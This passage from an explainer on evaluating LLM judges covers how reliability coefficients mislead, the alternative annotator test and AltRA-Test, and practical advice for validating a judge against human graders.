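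KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / s²)

Here p_j is the share of answers that meet criterion j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. Suppose there are ten criteria and half of the answers meet each one, so the sum of p_j(1 − p_j) is 2.5. If the total scores have a variance of 5, KR-20 is 0.56. If the answers are more alike and the variance is 3, KR-20 falls to 0.19, even if the judge made no mistakes in either case.

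Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge short science answers built so that the correct verdict on every criterion was known. Of its 210 outputs, 180 were usable, and 4.7% of the verdicts were wrong. The reliability coefficient KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so anyone who read 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have given a flawless grader the same rating. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers varied moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

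The other two formulas have similar problems when used to check pass-or-fail decisions. The judge's real accuracy on these decisions was 0.90 to 0.96. The dependability index was only 0.54 to 0.68, depending on the pass mark. It looks like a probability of being right but measures distances from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was also too low, at 0.75 to 0.85, because it treats the ten criteria as a sample from a longer list and counts chance variation in that sample as error.

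All three formulas use one set of verdicts from one judge with one prompt, so they can't separate the judge's errors from differences between the answers. Repeating the same prompt would reveal only random variation. Zhu recommends also computing any such coefficient on the correct labels, and reporting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer didn't contain and rejected only 0.1% of those it did contain, which shows that it was too lenient.

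### The alternative annotator test

Error rates and correlations don't say when a judge is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule for this. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 answers:

1. Leave out one person. On each answer, measure how close that person's score and the judge's score are to the remaining people's scores.
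2. Find P_judge, the share of answers on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and P_person, the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether P_judge is greater than P_person − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. If the result is statistically significant, the judge beats that person.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for multiple tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

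Suppose ε is 0.2 and there are 100 answers. If the judge is closer on 25, the person is closer on 25 and they tie on 50, both shares are 0.75. The test statistic is (0 − 0.2)/(0.71/√100), or −2.8, and the judge wins. If the person is closer on 30 answers and the judge on 20, the shares are 0.80 and 0.70. The gap of 0.10 is still less than ε, but the statistic is only −1.4, which isn't significant. With 400 answers in the same proportions, the statistic would be −2.9 and the judge would win, even though the person was closer more often.

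On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompting method. This count is generous because a dataset was included if any of up to 24 combinations of model and method passed.

The test can also favour a judge whose score falls between the examiners' scores. On the first contested Thai answer, examiners A, B and C gave 1, 7 and 8, and Claude gave 5.5, which fits neither reading of the regulation. The test compares Claude with each examiner by root-mean-square distance from the other two examiners' scores, and Claude is closer than A (2.1 against 6.5), B (3.6 against 4.3) and C (3.4 against 5.0). Counting exact matches would not give Claude this advantage.

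*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea for cases where different people grade different answers. The test repeatedly resamples the answers, draws at least three human scores for each, and replaces one with the judge's score. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by up to 10%, so a human alpha of 0.60 may fall as low as 0.56. The allowance is smaller for larger panels. The judge passes if at least 95% of the resamples stay within the allowance.

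About 100 answers are often enough for the test. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%), or in 95 (47%) when each judge used its best prompt for the dataset. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that the graders share too little judgment to preserve. They also warn that a judge can pass while ignoring a minority of graders. In the Thai study, replacing any one examiner with Claude would have raised alpha from 0.36 to between 0.39 and 0.72, although Claude's reading of the contested answers was never close to examiner A's.

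### Validating a judge for a particular task

A sound validation uses human scores for the same kind of answers that the judge will grade, and holds some of those answers back for testing, because prompts, corrections and pass marks chosen on one set of answers will look better on that set than they really are. Ideally, several people grade the held-back answers independently, so that the judge and each person can be compared with the other graders in the same way.

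The results should include exact matches, average error and bias as well as a rank correlation. The most important measure depends on whether the scores will be used to rank models or to decide who passes an exam.

Correlations estimated from small samples are very uncertain. An observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.85 with 15 answers, 0.46 to 0.71 with 100, and 0.54 to 0.65 with 500. The correlations for Bloom's judges were imprecise because they came from only 40 transcripts. Several answers to the same question also carry less information than the same number of answers to different questions, so Zhu resampled whole questions to calculate intervals. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* resampled individual answers even though each question had three answers, so its intervals are probably too narrow.

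Evaluators should also read the answers on which the judge and human graders differ most, because an average can hide a few serious failures. Nagl describes a test by Karp and colleagues on a Polish exam for the board that hears public-procurement appeals. A model judge given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis awarded three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental legal errors. Reading such cases can reveal errors the judge tends to miss, a human mistake or, as with the Thai regulation, a rule that doesn't specify what to do.
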